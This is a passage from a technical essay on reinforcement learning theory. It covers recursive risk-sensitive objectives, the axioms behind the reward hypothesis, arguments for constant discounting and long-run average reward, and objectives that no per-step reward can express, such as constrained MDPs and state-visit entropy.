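There is another way to combine recursion with an attitude to risk. Instead of applying a utility to the final total, one can replace the random remainder by its certainty equivalent at every step:

$$V(s) = \max_a f\big(r(s,a),\; \mu(V(S'))\big), \qquad \mu(X) = g^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[g(X)]\big),$$

where $S'$ is the random next state. The approach goes back to *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978) by the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus. The recursion survives for any monotone $f$, because a better remainder in any next state never lowers $\mu$. The agent can plan backwards, keep one number per state and ignore the past, and $f$ does not have to be affine.

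The value can depend on when the agent learns what will happen. For example, let $f(r, v) = r + v$ and let $g$ be the square root. Suppose the agent earns 9 in the first step and then either 0 or 16, depending on a coin toss.

- If the toss comes after the first step, the remainder is worth $((0 + 4)/2)^2 = 4$, and the total is 9 + 4 = 13.
- If the toss comes before the first step, the agent faces a total of 9 or 25, which is worth $((3 + 5)/2)^2 = 16$.

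Whether the coin is tossed early or late, the reward sequences (9, 0) and (9, 16) are equally likely, and the agent has no decision to make. Any score of these sequences therefore has the same expectation in both cases and can't represent the preference for an early toss. Kreps and Porteus therefore studied "temporal lotteries", which Pitis compares to his prospects because neither resolves the uncertainty in advance.

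Applying the utility once at the end gives the same result as taking certainty equivalents at each step when the certainty equivalent $\mu$ satisfies $\mu(r + X) = r + \mu(X)$. This condition holds for linear and exponential utilities. With discounting, the two methods no longer agree for the exponential utility.

Someone who would give up some reward to learn the outcome sooner may want a recursive objective, but others can adopt one by accident. A solver that computes $\max(r, \mathbb{E}[V])$ at each step optimises a recursive value, with the plain mean as its certainty equivalent, rather than the expected maximum. After a 5, it assigns a value of 6 to a sure 6 and a value of 5 to an even chance of 0 or 10, so it rejects the gamble even though the gamble's expected maximum is 7.5. Averaging the scores of recorded trajectories won't reveal the difference, because the recursive value isn't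 an average of such scores.

### Objections to the axioms

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves that rewards can express exactly the goals that satisfy five axioms. This result is useful only to the extent that the axioms are plausible. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that researchers should treat the axioms as restrictions, not as a licence to write every goal as a reward. David Abel, who co-authored both papers, accepts the theorem.

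One objection is to the completeness axiom. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice are incomparable, and Abel and colleagues ask what common currency could be used to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. A reward function has to give a ratio between any two such things. Bowling and colleagues had already noted that completeness allows indifference, but that indifference differs from having no preference. They point to Robert Aumann's 1962 version of utility theory, which omits the axiom. The theorem therefore doesn't help a designer who cannot rank two outcomes, and any reward function they write will rank the outcomes anyway.

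The Allais paradox is a more concrete challenge to independence. People first choose between a sure million and a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the sure million. They then choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, and many of the same people choose the 10% chance of five million. The two decisions differ only in an 89% chance of an outcome that both options share, which is a million in the first decision and nothing in the second. Independence implies that this shared part should not affect the choice.

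The independence axiom allows some risk-sensitive objectives, so Abel and colleagues are too broad in concluding that it rejects them. An agent with an exponential utility and $\lambda = -0.2$ turns down some gambles with a higher mean than the alternative, yet satisfies independence and memorylessness. If no step value is negative, its multipliers $e^{\lambda r}$ are at most 1, so it also satisfies the fifth axiom. Independence does exclude risk attitudes that depend on the whole distribution, such as a penalty on its variance.

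*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* contains two replies to objections of this kind. The first is that experiments on human irrationality concern how people behave, whereas the axioms concern how someone would state a goal. The distinction is fair for a designer who can reflect on the goal, but it does not cover people who still endorse their Allais choices after seeing that they conflict with the axioms.

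The second reply derives a weaker principle, sequential consistency, from independence. The authors find this principle much harder to reject. Under it, the best way to continue from a possible history does not change when that history actually happens. Someone who rejects independence may have to accept plans they will want to abandon halfway.

The recursive certainty equivalents, however, keep sequential consistency but give up independence. With the square root, a sure 25 in the first step is as good as 9 followed by 16. Now mix each of them with 9 followed by 0, with equal probability. The first mixture gives 25 or 9 in the first step and is worth 16. The second gives a certain 9 and then 16 or 0, and is worth 13. Independence would require the two mixtures to be equally good, so this agent violates it, even though it never wants to abandon its plan.

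## Why discounted summation is the usual choice

The axioms in the previous section allow each transition to have its own multiplier, but most work in reinforcement learning uses a single discount factor for all transitions. According to Pitis, researchers have historically done this for practical reasons. In 2019 he knew of no study that derived the standard model from axioms for general rationality. There are still arguments for adding step values, discounting them and keeping the discount rate constant, but they differ in strength and need different assumptions.

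### Addition after rescaling

The argument for adding is algebraic. Suppose an aggregator $f$ combines two numbers from an interval into a third number from the same interval. Suppose also that it is continuous, associative and strictly increasing in both arguments. The mathematician János Aczél proved that $f$ is then addition on another scale. There is a continuous, strictly increasing function $\varphi$ with

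$$f(x, y) = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \varphi(y)\big).$$

In other words, one can convert both numbers with $\varphi$, add them, and convert the result back.

Couceiro and Marichal (2011), in *Aczélian n-ary semigroups*, extend the theorem to operations with more than two arguments. Their proof constructs the scale $\varphi$ by choosing a unit $c$ that gets larger when combined with itself and measuring every other number in copies of $c$. For the product with $c = 2$, one copy of 10 lies between three copies of 2 (which multiply to 8) and four copies (16), so 10 measures between 3 and 4. Ten copies of 10 lie between 33 and 34 copies of 2, so 10 measures between 3.3 and 3.4. As the number of copies of 10 grows, these bounds converge to the base-2 logarithm of 10, about 3.32. Associativity lets us count copies without tracking brackets, and strict monotonicity keeps the comparisons consistent.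 Changing the unit multiplies $\varphi$ by a constant, and $\varphi$ is otherwise unique.

The table applies the theorem to the sequence 2, 5, 1.

| Aggregator | Rescaling φ | Step values after rescaling | Their sum | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, positive values | log x | 0.69, 1.61, 0 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Power sum √(x² + y²), positive values | x² | 4, 25, 1 | 30 | 5.48 |
| log(eˣ + eʸ) | eˣ | 7.4, 148.4, 2.7 | 158.5 | 5.07 |

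Since $\varphi$ is increasing, a trajectory with a higher return also has a higher rescaled sum. If nothing is random, we can optimize any of these objectives by replacing each step value $r$ with $\varphi(r)$ and using an ordinary solver for sums.

When outcomes are random, the rescaling changes the objective, as it did when we took logarithms of a product. For the power sum, a solver that maximises the expected sum of squares chooses an even chance of a return of 1 or 8 over a certain return of 5, because the expected square is 32.5 for the gamble and 25 for the certain return. The gamble has the lower expected return, 4.5 compared with 5.

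The maximum is continuous and associative, but the theorem does not apply to it because it is not strictly increasing. Both max(3, 5) and max(4, 5) are 5, so $\varphi$ would have to satisfy $\varphi(3) + \varphi(5) = \varphi(4) + \varphi(5)$, which is impossible if it gives 3 and 4 different values. Couceiro and Marichal's proof also shows that, under the theorem's conditions, at most one number can stay the same when combined with itself, as 0 does under addition, whereas every number does so under the maximum. The maximum is nevertheless a limit of rescaled sums. Raising the power in the second row from 2 to 10 already brings the return of 2, 5, 1 within 0.0001 of 5.

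Aczél's theorem explains why addition is so common, but it can't justify discounting. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) points out that every aggregator that meets the theorem's conditions is symmetric, so the order of the step values doesn't affect the return. Making early rewards count for more therefore requires dropping one of the conditions, and the discounted sum drops associativity.

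A companion theorem does cover discounting. Arrange four numbers in a square, combine the two in each row, and then combine the results. If combining the columns first always gives the same answer, the operation is bisymmetric. The discounted sum has this property, because with rows $x, y$ and $u, v$ both orders give $x + \gamma y + \gamma u + \gamma^2 v$. *On noncontinuous bisymmetric strictly monotone operations* (2026) restates the converse, a result from a book by Aczél and Dhombres. Every continuous, strictly monotone and bisymmetric operation satisfies

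$$\varphi\big(f(r, v)\big) = A\,\varphi(r) + B\,\varphi(v) + C$$

for some scale $\varphi$ and constants $A$, $B$ and $C$. On that scale the step value is $A\varphi(r) + C$ and the multiplier is always $B$. But it is hard to see why an objective should be bisymmetric. Combining the rows first puts the return of a segment in the place of a single step value, which never happens when an agent scores a trajectory. The theorem also allows $B$ to exceed 1.

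### Samuelson's formula

The discounted sum became standard in economics before it did in reinforcement learning. In *A Note on Measurement of Utility* (1937), Paul Samuelson wrote the utility of a stream of income $x(t)$ from time 0 to $b$ as

$$J = \int_0^b U\big(x(t)\big)\, e^{-\pi t}\, dt,$$

where $U$ is the utility of income at one moment and $\pi$ is the discount rate. With separate steps instead of continuous time, $e^{-\pi}$ is the discount factor $\gamma$.

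*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure how much utility people get from income, not to explain how they should decide over time. He needed choices over time for the measurement, so he imagined a person who receives a sum of money, spends it over a fixed period, and earns interest on whatever is left. If the person maximises $J$, one can work out the shape of $U$ from the pattern of spending. One can also find the discount rate, which equals the interest rate at which the person spends the same amount at every moment.

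He assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity", and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise an integral of this form. He also dismissed the idea that such an investigation could influence ethical judgments about policy. But he noticed that a person who discounts in this way and reconsiders at every moment will keep to the original spending plan. This observation later became one of the main arguments for the formula.

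### Koopmans's postulates

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started from conditions on the utility of endless sequences of consumption instead of from a formula. Nothing in his model is random. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains his five postulates, which in the terms used here are:

- Continuity: a slight change to a sequence does not change its utility drastically.
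- Sensitivity: changing only the first step can change the utility.
- Non-complementarity: which of two first steps is better does not depend on what follows, and which of two continuations is better does not depend on the first step.
- Stationarity: if two sequences start with the same step, removing it and moving everything else forward by one step does not change which sequence is better.
- Boundedness: there is a best sequence and a worst one.

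Stationarity requires $u(r, x) \ge u(r, y)$ if and only if $u(x) \ge u(y)$. This implies the equal-remainders criterion, so the return is recursive, with $u(r, x) = f(r, u(x))$ for some aggregator $f$. Stationarity also makes $f$ strictly monotone. Koopmans proved that the postulates together imply impatience, a preference for having good things sooner, at least for broad classes of sequences.

They do not imply that the return is a discounted sum. Suppose step values lie between 0 and 10, and the agent becomes less patient after a good step:

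$$f(r, v) = r + (0.9 - 0.04r)\,v.$$

The multiplier is 0.9 after a step worth 0 and 0.5 after a step worth 10. Returns range from 0 to 20, where $f$ increases in both arguments. All five postulates hold, but no constant discount factor gives the same ranking. Comparing trajectories that start with 10 and then 0 to trajectories that start with 5 and then 8 shows this.

- If only zeros follow, the first start is worth 10 and the second is worth 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 10.6.
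- If tens follow forever, which are worth 20, the first start is worth 10 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 20) = 19 and the second is worth 5 + 0.7 × (8 + 0.58 × 20) = 18.72.

With some return functions, which of two starts to a trajectory is better depends on what comes after them. This can't happen under a discounted sum if the starts are the same length, because the same continuation adds the same amount to both returns.

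To get a discounted sum, one has to rule out such cases with a further condition. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call it initial-tradeoff independence. It requires that a preference between two versions of the first two steps does not depend on the shared continuation. Stationarity then carries the condition over to later pairs of steps, and with some continuity the utility becomes a sum with a separate function for each step:

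$$w_1(r_1) + w_2(r_2) + w_3(r_3) + \cdots$$

If we add the same step to the front of every sequence, $w_2$ scores the old first step, $w_3$ scores the old second step, and so on, but by stationarity the ranking stays the same. Two sums that rank all sequences the same way can differ only by a positive factor and added constants. Each function is therefore the previous one multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$, plus a constant.

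These preferences determine $\gamma$ uniquely, but only because the sequences contain rewards at several dates. If every option is a single reward $x$ after $t$ steps, the scores $x \times 0.5^t$ and $x^2 \times 0.25^t$ rank the options identically, since the second is the square of the first. Fievet traces this point to a 1982 paper by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein. Asking people whether they want 10 now or 16 later therefore reveals a discount factor only if one already knows how they value the amounts.

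Koopmans's proof had a gap involving infinite sums. He assumed preferences over all sequences, which, as Bleichrodt and colleagues explain, forces the utility of a single step to be bounded. If it were unbounded, step values could grow so fast that their discounted utilities never fell below 1, and the total would be infinite. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude such sequences by admitting a sequence only if some constant sequence is equally good and the distant future has little influence on how it compares with constant sequences. The problem does not arise for an agent whose rewards are bounded.

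Epstein (1983) extended the postulates to random outcomes, which restricts the form of the utility function further. The result is an affine recursion like the one in the previous section, with multipliers that are at most 1 but can vary from step to step. The additional independence condition makes the discount rate constant. One can reasonably reject that condition if good steps make later ones more or less valuable, as when a large meal makes the next one less enjoyable.

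Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in the model, because experiments with people contradict it. It also fails for a robot whose shift ends at a fixed time. With two periods left, the robot may prefer 16 cans in the next period to 10 now. If both are delayed by one period, the 16 cans would arrive after the shift ends, so the robot would prefer the 10.

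### Weights that keep plans unchanged

In 1955, Robert Strotz proved the converse of Samuelson's observation about unchanged plans. Suppose an agent always weights a step value by its delay, using a positive weight $d_k$ for a delay of $k$ steps. If the agent never changes its plans merely because time has passed, the weights must be geometric, meaning that $d_k = d_0\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$.

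To prove this, suppose the agent can have a reward $a$ at some date or $b$ one step later. When the earlier date arrives, it prefers $a$ if $a\,d_0 > b\,d_1$, or equivalently $a/b > d_1/d_0$. When the date was still $k$ steps away, it preferred $a$ if $a/b > d_{k+1}/d_k$. If these two ratios of weights differed, we could choose $a$ and $b$ so that $a/b$ lies between them, and the agent would change its mind. The ratio must therefore be the same for every $k$. Calling it $\gamma$ gives $d_k = \gamma^k d_0$. Conversely, geometric weights never cause a change of plan, because waiting one step divides the weights of all future rewards by the same $\gamma$.

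Hyperbolic weights, such as $d_k = 1/(1+k)$, fail this condition. If the agent can have 10 now or 16 one step later, it compares 10 with 16/2 = 8 and takes the 10. If the same choice is five steps away, it compares 10/6 ≈ 1.67 with 16/7 ≈ 2.29 and plans to wait for the 16. One step before the choice, it compares 5 with 5.33 and still plans to wait. It switches to the 10 only when the 10 is immediately available. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a human example. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they would rather have the $100 at once.

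Such reversals can prevent an agent from collecting any reward. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on as it waits. Suppose the agent counts only the current step and the next one, both with full weight. It prefers 2/3 in the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. At the next step it prefers 3/4 to 2/3 for the same reason, and it keeps waiting forever. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the first four options at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so it waits twice and then collects 3/4.

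Game-playing programs often use this kind of short horizon, looking a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter write that serious inconsistency seems rare in these programs, presumably because most such games do not reward waiting in this way. They also prove that small departures from consistent weights cause only small losses, so rounding errors in a geometric discount do little harm. An agent that knows its weights are inconsistent may benefit from giving up some reward to commit itself in advance.

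Consistency alone does not require geometric weights. Lattimore and Hutter let the weights change with the agent's age, and show that its plans stay the same in every environment exactly when the weights it uses at different ages are proportional for all future dates. Any fixed weights are therefore consistent if they depend on the date instead of the delay. For example, if the weight for date $t$ is always $1/(1+t)$, counted from the start, an agent that reaches date 5 still compares 10/6 with 16/7 and waits for the 16 as planned. Counting all rewards equally until a fixed final date is also consistent, as *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes, but using a horizon that moves with the agent is not.

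The argument for geometric weights therefore needs a second premise, that the agent applies the same rule at every date. Engineers have a practical reason to want this. An agent whose weights depend on the date needs a clock, and its best action in a state can change over time, whereas with geometric weights one value per state is enough. This makes geometric weights simpler, but an agent with a clock in its state can be just as consistent.

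### Finite totals and convergence

Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. If no step value is larger than $R$ in size, then

$$\Big|\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big| \;\le\; R\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{R}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most 5 cans per period, the return can't exceed 50. Everything after the first $n$ steps contributes at most $\gamma^n$ times this bound, which is less than 1% of the bound when $n = 44$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reaching that level takes 459 steps.

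Other weights can keep sums finite as well. The hyperbolic weights $1/(1+t)$ have an infinite sum, but their squares add up to about 1.64. What geometric weights offer in addition is a Bellman equation with a single value per state and a simple proof that one can solve it. Write $TV$ for the result of applying the optimality equation once to a table of values $V$:

$$(TV)(s) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\big].$$

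Let $V$ and $W$ be two tables that differ by at most $D$ in any state. For a given action, both calculations use the same step values, so the results differ only by $\gamma$ times an average of differences no larger than $D$. Taking the maximum over actions can't enlarge the gap, because the largest number in a list changes by no more than the entry that changes most. The new tables therefore differ by at most $\gamma D$.

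This is the contraction property mentioned earlier, and it implies that the equation has exactly one solution. A solution exists because applying $T$ repeatedly produces tables that get closer and closer together and so approach a limit. If $V$ and $W$ are both solutions, applying $T$ leaves them unchanged, so the largest difference between them is at most $\gamma$ times itself and must be 0. From any starting table, each application of $T$ multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. The error therefore falls below 1% of its initial size after at most 44 rounds if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 459 if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

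These guarantees are a strong reason to use discounting in an algorithm, but they don't determine what the agent ought to value. A designer who lowers $\gamma$ to speed up the calculation may also change which policy is best.

### Discounting as a chance of termination

There is one reading under which the discount factor describes the world instead of a taste for early rewards. Suppose the process ends with probability $1 - \gamma$ after every step. The agent then survives to collect the reward at time $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected undiscounted total is

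$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the process lasts ten steps on average. If an agent actually faces a constant risk of breaking down or being switched off, discounting is the correct way to maximise its expected total reward.

Discounting and random termination give the same expected total, but the totals can vary differently. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a discounted return of exactly 10. If the episode instead has a 0.1 chance of ending after each step, the undiscounted total also averages 10, but its standard deviation is about 9.5. Someone who cares about risk therefore has to decide which one they mean.

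The reading also sheds some light on hyperbolic weights. Suppose the designer does not know the survival probability and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of surviving $t$ steps is then

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^t\, d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+t},$$

which is exactly the hyperbolic weight from before. But this agent has no reason to reverse its plans. Surviving five steps is evidence that the risk is low, and the chance of surviving one more is then (1/7)/(1/6) = 6/7 instead of the initial 1/2. It compares 10 with 16 × 6/7 ≈ 13.7 and waits for the 16, as it had planned. The reversal occurs only if the agent starts again from a weight of 1/2 at every date and ignores what its own survival has taught it.

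### The long-run average reward

For a process that never ends, an alternative to discounting is to maximise the average reward per step,

$$\rho = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big].$$

Putting one more step in front of an endless trajectory does not change this average, since a single number divided by $T$ vanishes in the limit. The aggregator is therefore $f(r, v) = v$. It is monotone and affine, with a step value of 0 and a multiplier of 1, so it passes all the tests so far. But its Bellman equation for a fixed policy is

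$$V(s) = \sum_{a, s'} \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s'),$$

and any constant solves it. The rewards do not even appear. Without a last step to start from, the recursion is true but does not determine a value.

The remedy is to keep track of how far the rewards rise above or fall below the average. For a fixed policy, let $h(s)$ be the differential value of state $s$, which satisfies

$$h(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r - \rho + h(s')\,\big].$$

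Both $\rho$ and $h$ are unknown. If the process ends up in the same recurring set of states wherever it starts, the equation determines $\rho$, and determines $h$ up to an added constant. When we average both sides over the states that the policy visits in the long run, the $h$ terms cancel, which leaves $\rho$ equal to the average reward. To find the best policy, we replace the average over actions with a maximum.

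For example, suppose a robot starts with a flat battery and loses 3 in its first step, then earns 2 in every step after that. Its long-run average reward is 2 per step. If we set the differential value of the running state to 0, the value of the initial state is −3 − 2 + 0 = −5, because the robot gets −3 instead of 2 in one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the running state is worth 20 and the initial state is worth −3 + 0.9 × 20 = 15, so the difference is also 5.

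The long-run average violates Koopmans's sensitivity postulate because changing the reward on the first step, or on any finite number of steps, doesn't affect it. For example, a robot that earns nothing for its first thousand steps and 2 per step thereafter has the same average as one that earns 2 from the start. HET Website describes the corresponding dilemma for social planning. Without discounting, an endless future can outweigh any sacrifice by the present generation, but with discounting, damage in the far future hardly counts. Long-run averages therefore suit tasks in which the start-up period is unimportant, such as running a machine for years, better than tasks in which early mistakes have serious consequences.

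### Objections to a constant discount

If the long-run average is what matters, discounting can lead an agent to choose the wrong policy. Suppose an agent must commit either to a job that gives a reward of 1 at every step or to one that gives the repeating sequence 0, 0, 0, 8. The second job's average reward is twice as high. But the discounted returns are $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $8\gamma^3/(1-\gamma^4)$, so for any $\gamma$ below about 0.67 the agent chooses the first. A discount factor close enough to 1 gives the right choice here, but it slows convergence.

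In some settings the discount factor has no effect on the goal at all. An agent that represents its policy with a limited number of parameters can't always act optimally in every state, so one needs a single score to compare policies. For an endless task, a natural score is the discounted value averaged over the states that the policy visits in the long run. Call it $J$. By the Bellman equation, $J$ is the average reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. In the long run the agent visits next states in the same proportions as current ones, so

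$$J = \rho + \gamma J, \qquad J = \frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}.$$

Every discount factor therefore ranks the policies in the same order, by their average reward. For example, if a policy alternates between earning 4 and 0, its two states have discounted values of 21.05 and 18.95 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Their average is 20, the mean reward of 2 divided by 0.1. In such a task $\gamma$ affects how the algorithm learns but is not part of the objective.

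A constant discount also links decisions that a designer may want to make separately. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, criticises the usual way of specifying a task for mixing the environment's dynamics with the learning objective. Her formalism lets the discount depend on the transition, which covers both tasks that end and tasks that continue. For the can-collecting robot, one could set the discount to 1 during a shift and to 0 on the transition from one shift to the next. The robot then maximises the number of cans per shift, even though the environment runs continuously. To change the objective to cans per week, one only has to set the discount to 0 between weeks instead of between shifts.

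Lattimore and Hutter describe a proposal to drop the discount and let the environment represent both the risk of delay and any preference for early or late rewards. They consider this elegant, and it can express more complex preferences over time than a list of weights. But they add that an explicit discount lets the designer directly adjust how short-sighted the agent is. Without a discount, sums stay finite only if the environment's rewards eventually shrink.

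Pitis presents his axioms as support for a slight generalisation of White's approach, in which the multiplier can also exceed 1. A variable discount can represent some objectives that a single constant can't, but not all of them, and a sum of two goals with different discount factors is still a problem.

Convergence is then less simple to guarantee, because a single application of the Bellman equation may not reduce the error if some multipliers equal 1. In the robot's case, convergence is guaranteed if every shift eventually ends, because the zero multiplier at the end removes any remaining error. Pitis proves a more general result for a fixed policy with finitely many states. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and $\Gamma$ the diagonal matrix of multipliers. If the powers of $\Gamma P$ shrink to zero, as his axiom about the distant future ensures under a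 mild technical condition, then $v = r + \Gamma P v$ has exactly one solution.

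## Recognising objectives that no step values can express

Why an objective fails the earlier tests determines which repair can work. If the objective scores single trajectories but the value of a step depends on what came before, adding that history to the state is enough. If the objective depends on how probable trajectories are, no score for single trajectories can represent it, however much the agent remembers. Designers also place requirements directly on policies. Some of these can be restated as trajectory objectives, while others concern situations that never arise.

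### Scores that depend on earlier steps

Suppose a robot should recharge exactly once per shift, and scores 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. A remainder with no recharge and a remainder with two both score 0. Adding a recharge before each one raises the first score to 1 but leaves the second at 0, so the score fails the equal-remainders criterion.

One can also find the problem by adding steps to the end of a history. A recharge changes the score by +1 if it is the first of the shift, by −1 if it is the second and by 0 after that. Under an affine aggregator, adding a transition $t$ after a history $h$ changes the return by $r(t)$ times the product of the multipliers along $h$. If the multipliers are positive, the sign of this change does not depend on $h$. So if the same transition raises the score of one history and lowers the score of another, no step values can express the objective.

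Step values can also fail to express a requirement about order, for a similar reason. Suppose a cleaning robot should vacuum before it mops, and a shift has two steps. Let vacuuming be worth $v$ and mopping $m$, with a constant discount $\gamma$ above 0. Vacuuming and then mopping must have a higher return than vacuuming twice, so $v + \gamma m > v + \gamma v$, which means $m > v$. It must also have a higher return than mopping twice, so $v + \gamma m > m + \gamma m$, which means $v > m$, and no values satisfy both conditions.

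Multipliers that depend on the transition solve this for two steps. If vacuuming has value 1 and multiplier 1, and mopping has value 2 and multiplier 0, the right order returns 3 and the other three sequences return 2. But this doesn't work for three steps. After an initial mop, "vacuum, mop" is a better continuation than "mop, vacuum". After an initial vacuum, the two are equally good because the robot vacuums before mopping either way. A multiplier of 0 for vacuuming would produce that tie, but the return after an initial vacuum would then be the same whether or not the robot ever mopped.

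Both examples need only a little extra memory. The robot has to keep track of whether it has recharged zero times, once or more than once, or whether it has vacuumed yet. The median and the semivariance also depend on earlier steps, but the memory they need grows with the length of the trajectory.

### Two goals with different discount factors

Per-step values also cannot always express a sum of two discounted sums. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can work or play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares mostly about playing today. Work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The return is the sum of the two discounted totals.

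| Plan | From play | From work | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But if the agent replans at the next step, it has the same options with the same values, so it plays again. It repeats this at every step and gets a return of 1.00, the lowest in the table.

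The table shows the reversal that causes this. Playing once and then working has a return of 3.20, compared with 3.00 for always working. Adding a step of play before each plan reverses their order, with returns of 3.18 and 3.20 respectively. The return therefore fails the monotonicity test, and backward optimisation can discard the better plan.

Pitis proves that different discount factors always cause a conflict of this kind. He assumes that the preferences for each goal satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and asks whether the combined preferences can too. He also requires that two plans that are equally good for every goal be equally good overall. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values. If two plans are equally good for the first goal but not for the second, their combined values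 differ only because of the second goal, so delaying both plans by one step multiplies the difference by the second goal's discount factor. The combined discount factor must therefore equal the second goal's. The same argument with the goals swapped shows that it must also equal the first goal's, so the two goals must have the same discount factor.

Pitis leaves open the possibility of imposing a single "objective" rate of time preference on all the goals, which would avoid the problem. But he sees no reason to assume that two people served by the same household robot discount the future equally.

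In the example, the only information the agent lacks is the date. Play at date $t$ contributes $0.5 \times 0.5^t$ and work contributes $0.3 \times 0.9^t$. Play is better at date 0 (0.5 against 0.3), and work is better at every later date, starting with date 1 (0.27 against 0.25).

### Mixing policies to test for a trajectory score

Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under some policy. If an objective ranks policies by the expected value of a trajectory score $u$, it ranks them by

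$$J(P) = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,u(\tau).$$

This is linear in the probabilities. If someone tosses a coin before the start and follows one policy with probability $p$ and another otherwise, the resulting distribution is $pP + (1-p)Q$, and

$$J\big(pP + (1-p)Q\big) = p\,J(P) + (1-p)\,J(Q).$$

Choosing between two policies by coin toss can therefore never rank above both of them or below both. The ranking must also satisfy the independence axiom, so mixing each of two policies with a third in the same proportion cannot reverse their order.

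One should look for violations in how an objective ranks policies, not in its formula. For example, the square of a positive expected score is not linear in the probabilities, but it ranks policies exactly as the expected score does.

A violation rules out every trajectory score, including scores that depend on the whole history, so remembering more of the past can't be a complete solution.

### Limits on an expected cost

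Designers often want to maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of another above some threshold, a problem called a constrained Markov decision process. Bowling and colleagues test such an objective in an environment where the agent chooses L or R twice. The agent must maximise the expected total of $r_1$ while keeping the expected total of $r_2$ at 0 or above, and any distribution that meets the constraint is preferred to any that does not.

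| History | Total of r₁ | Total of r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An even mixture of RL and RR has an expected $r_2$ of 0, so it meets the constraint and is preferred to getting LL for certain, which does not meet it. Mixing each option evenly with RR reverses this preference, which violates independence. The first option becomes RL with probability ¼ and RR with probability ¾, for an expected $r_1$ of 0.25. The second becomes an even mixture of LL and RR, with an expected $r_1$ of 0.5. Both now meet the constraint, so the second is preferred.

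Bowling and colleagues also offer a counterexample to continuity, but it relies on RR breaking the constraint, and according to their table RR meets it. The counterexample works with LL instead. An even mixture of RL and RR is better than an even mixture of LR and RR, which is better than LL. Mixing any amount of LL into the best option breaks the constraint and makes it worse than the middle option. Since the best option is better than the middle one when no LL is added, no proportion makes the two equally good, and continuity fails.

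Szepesvári (2020) uses an example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* to show what this means for the agent's behaviour. The agent starts in a left or a right state. In the left state it can stay or move right. If it stays, both rewards are 0. If it moves, the main reward is 1 and the constrained reward is −1. In the right state, both rewards are 1. Only the first step counts, and the expected constrained reward must be at least 0.

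Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8. If it always moves, its expected constrained reward is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, which is too low. If it always stays, its expected main reward is only 0.2. The best policy moves with probability ¼, which brings the expected constrained reward to 0 and the expected main reward to 0.4.

Adding the constrained reward to the main one with a weight $\lambda$ cannot make the right policy the only optimal one. Moving then gives a reward of $1 - \lambda$ and staying gives 0, so the agent always moves if $\lambda$ is below 1 and always stays if it is above. At $\lambda = 1$ every policy is optimal, including the right one and those that break the constraint. More generally, every ordinary reward has an optimal policy that does not randomise, so no such reward can make a randomising policy the only optimal one.

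Memory would not help either, because the best action in the left state depends on how often the agent would have started elsewhere. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, it should move with probability ⅔ instead of ¼, but its history in the left state is the same in both cases.

### Entropy of visited states

The goal of exploration may be to spread an agent's visits over all states. One measure of this is the entropy $-\sum_s d(s)\log d(s)$, where $d(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in state $s$. Entropy is 0 if the agent is always in one state and largest if it visits all states equally often.

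Suppose an agent picks one of two rooms at the start and stays there. Always picking the same room, whether left or right, gives an entropy of 0. Picking by a fair coin toss gives $d = (½, ½)$ and an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. The mixture has higher entropy than either of the policies it mixes, so no trajectory score can represent this objective.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that stationary reward functions cannot, in general, express goals that are convex functions of the distribution of visits. This class includes constrained problems and learning to imitate an expert.

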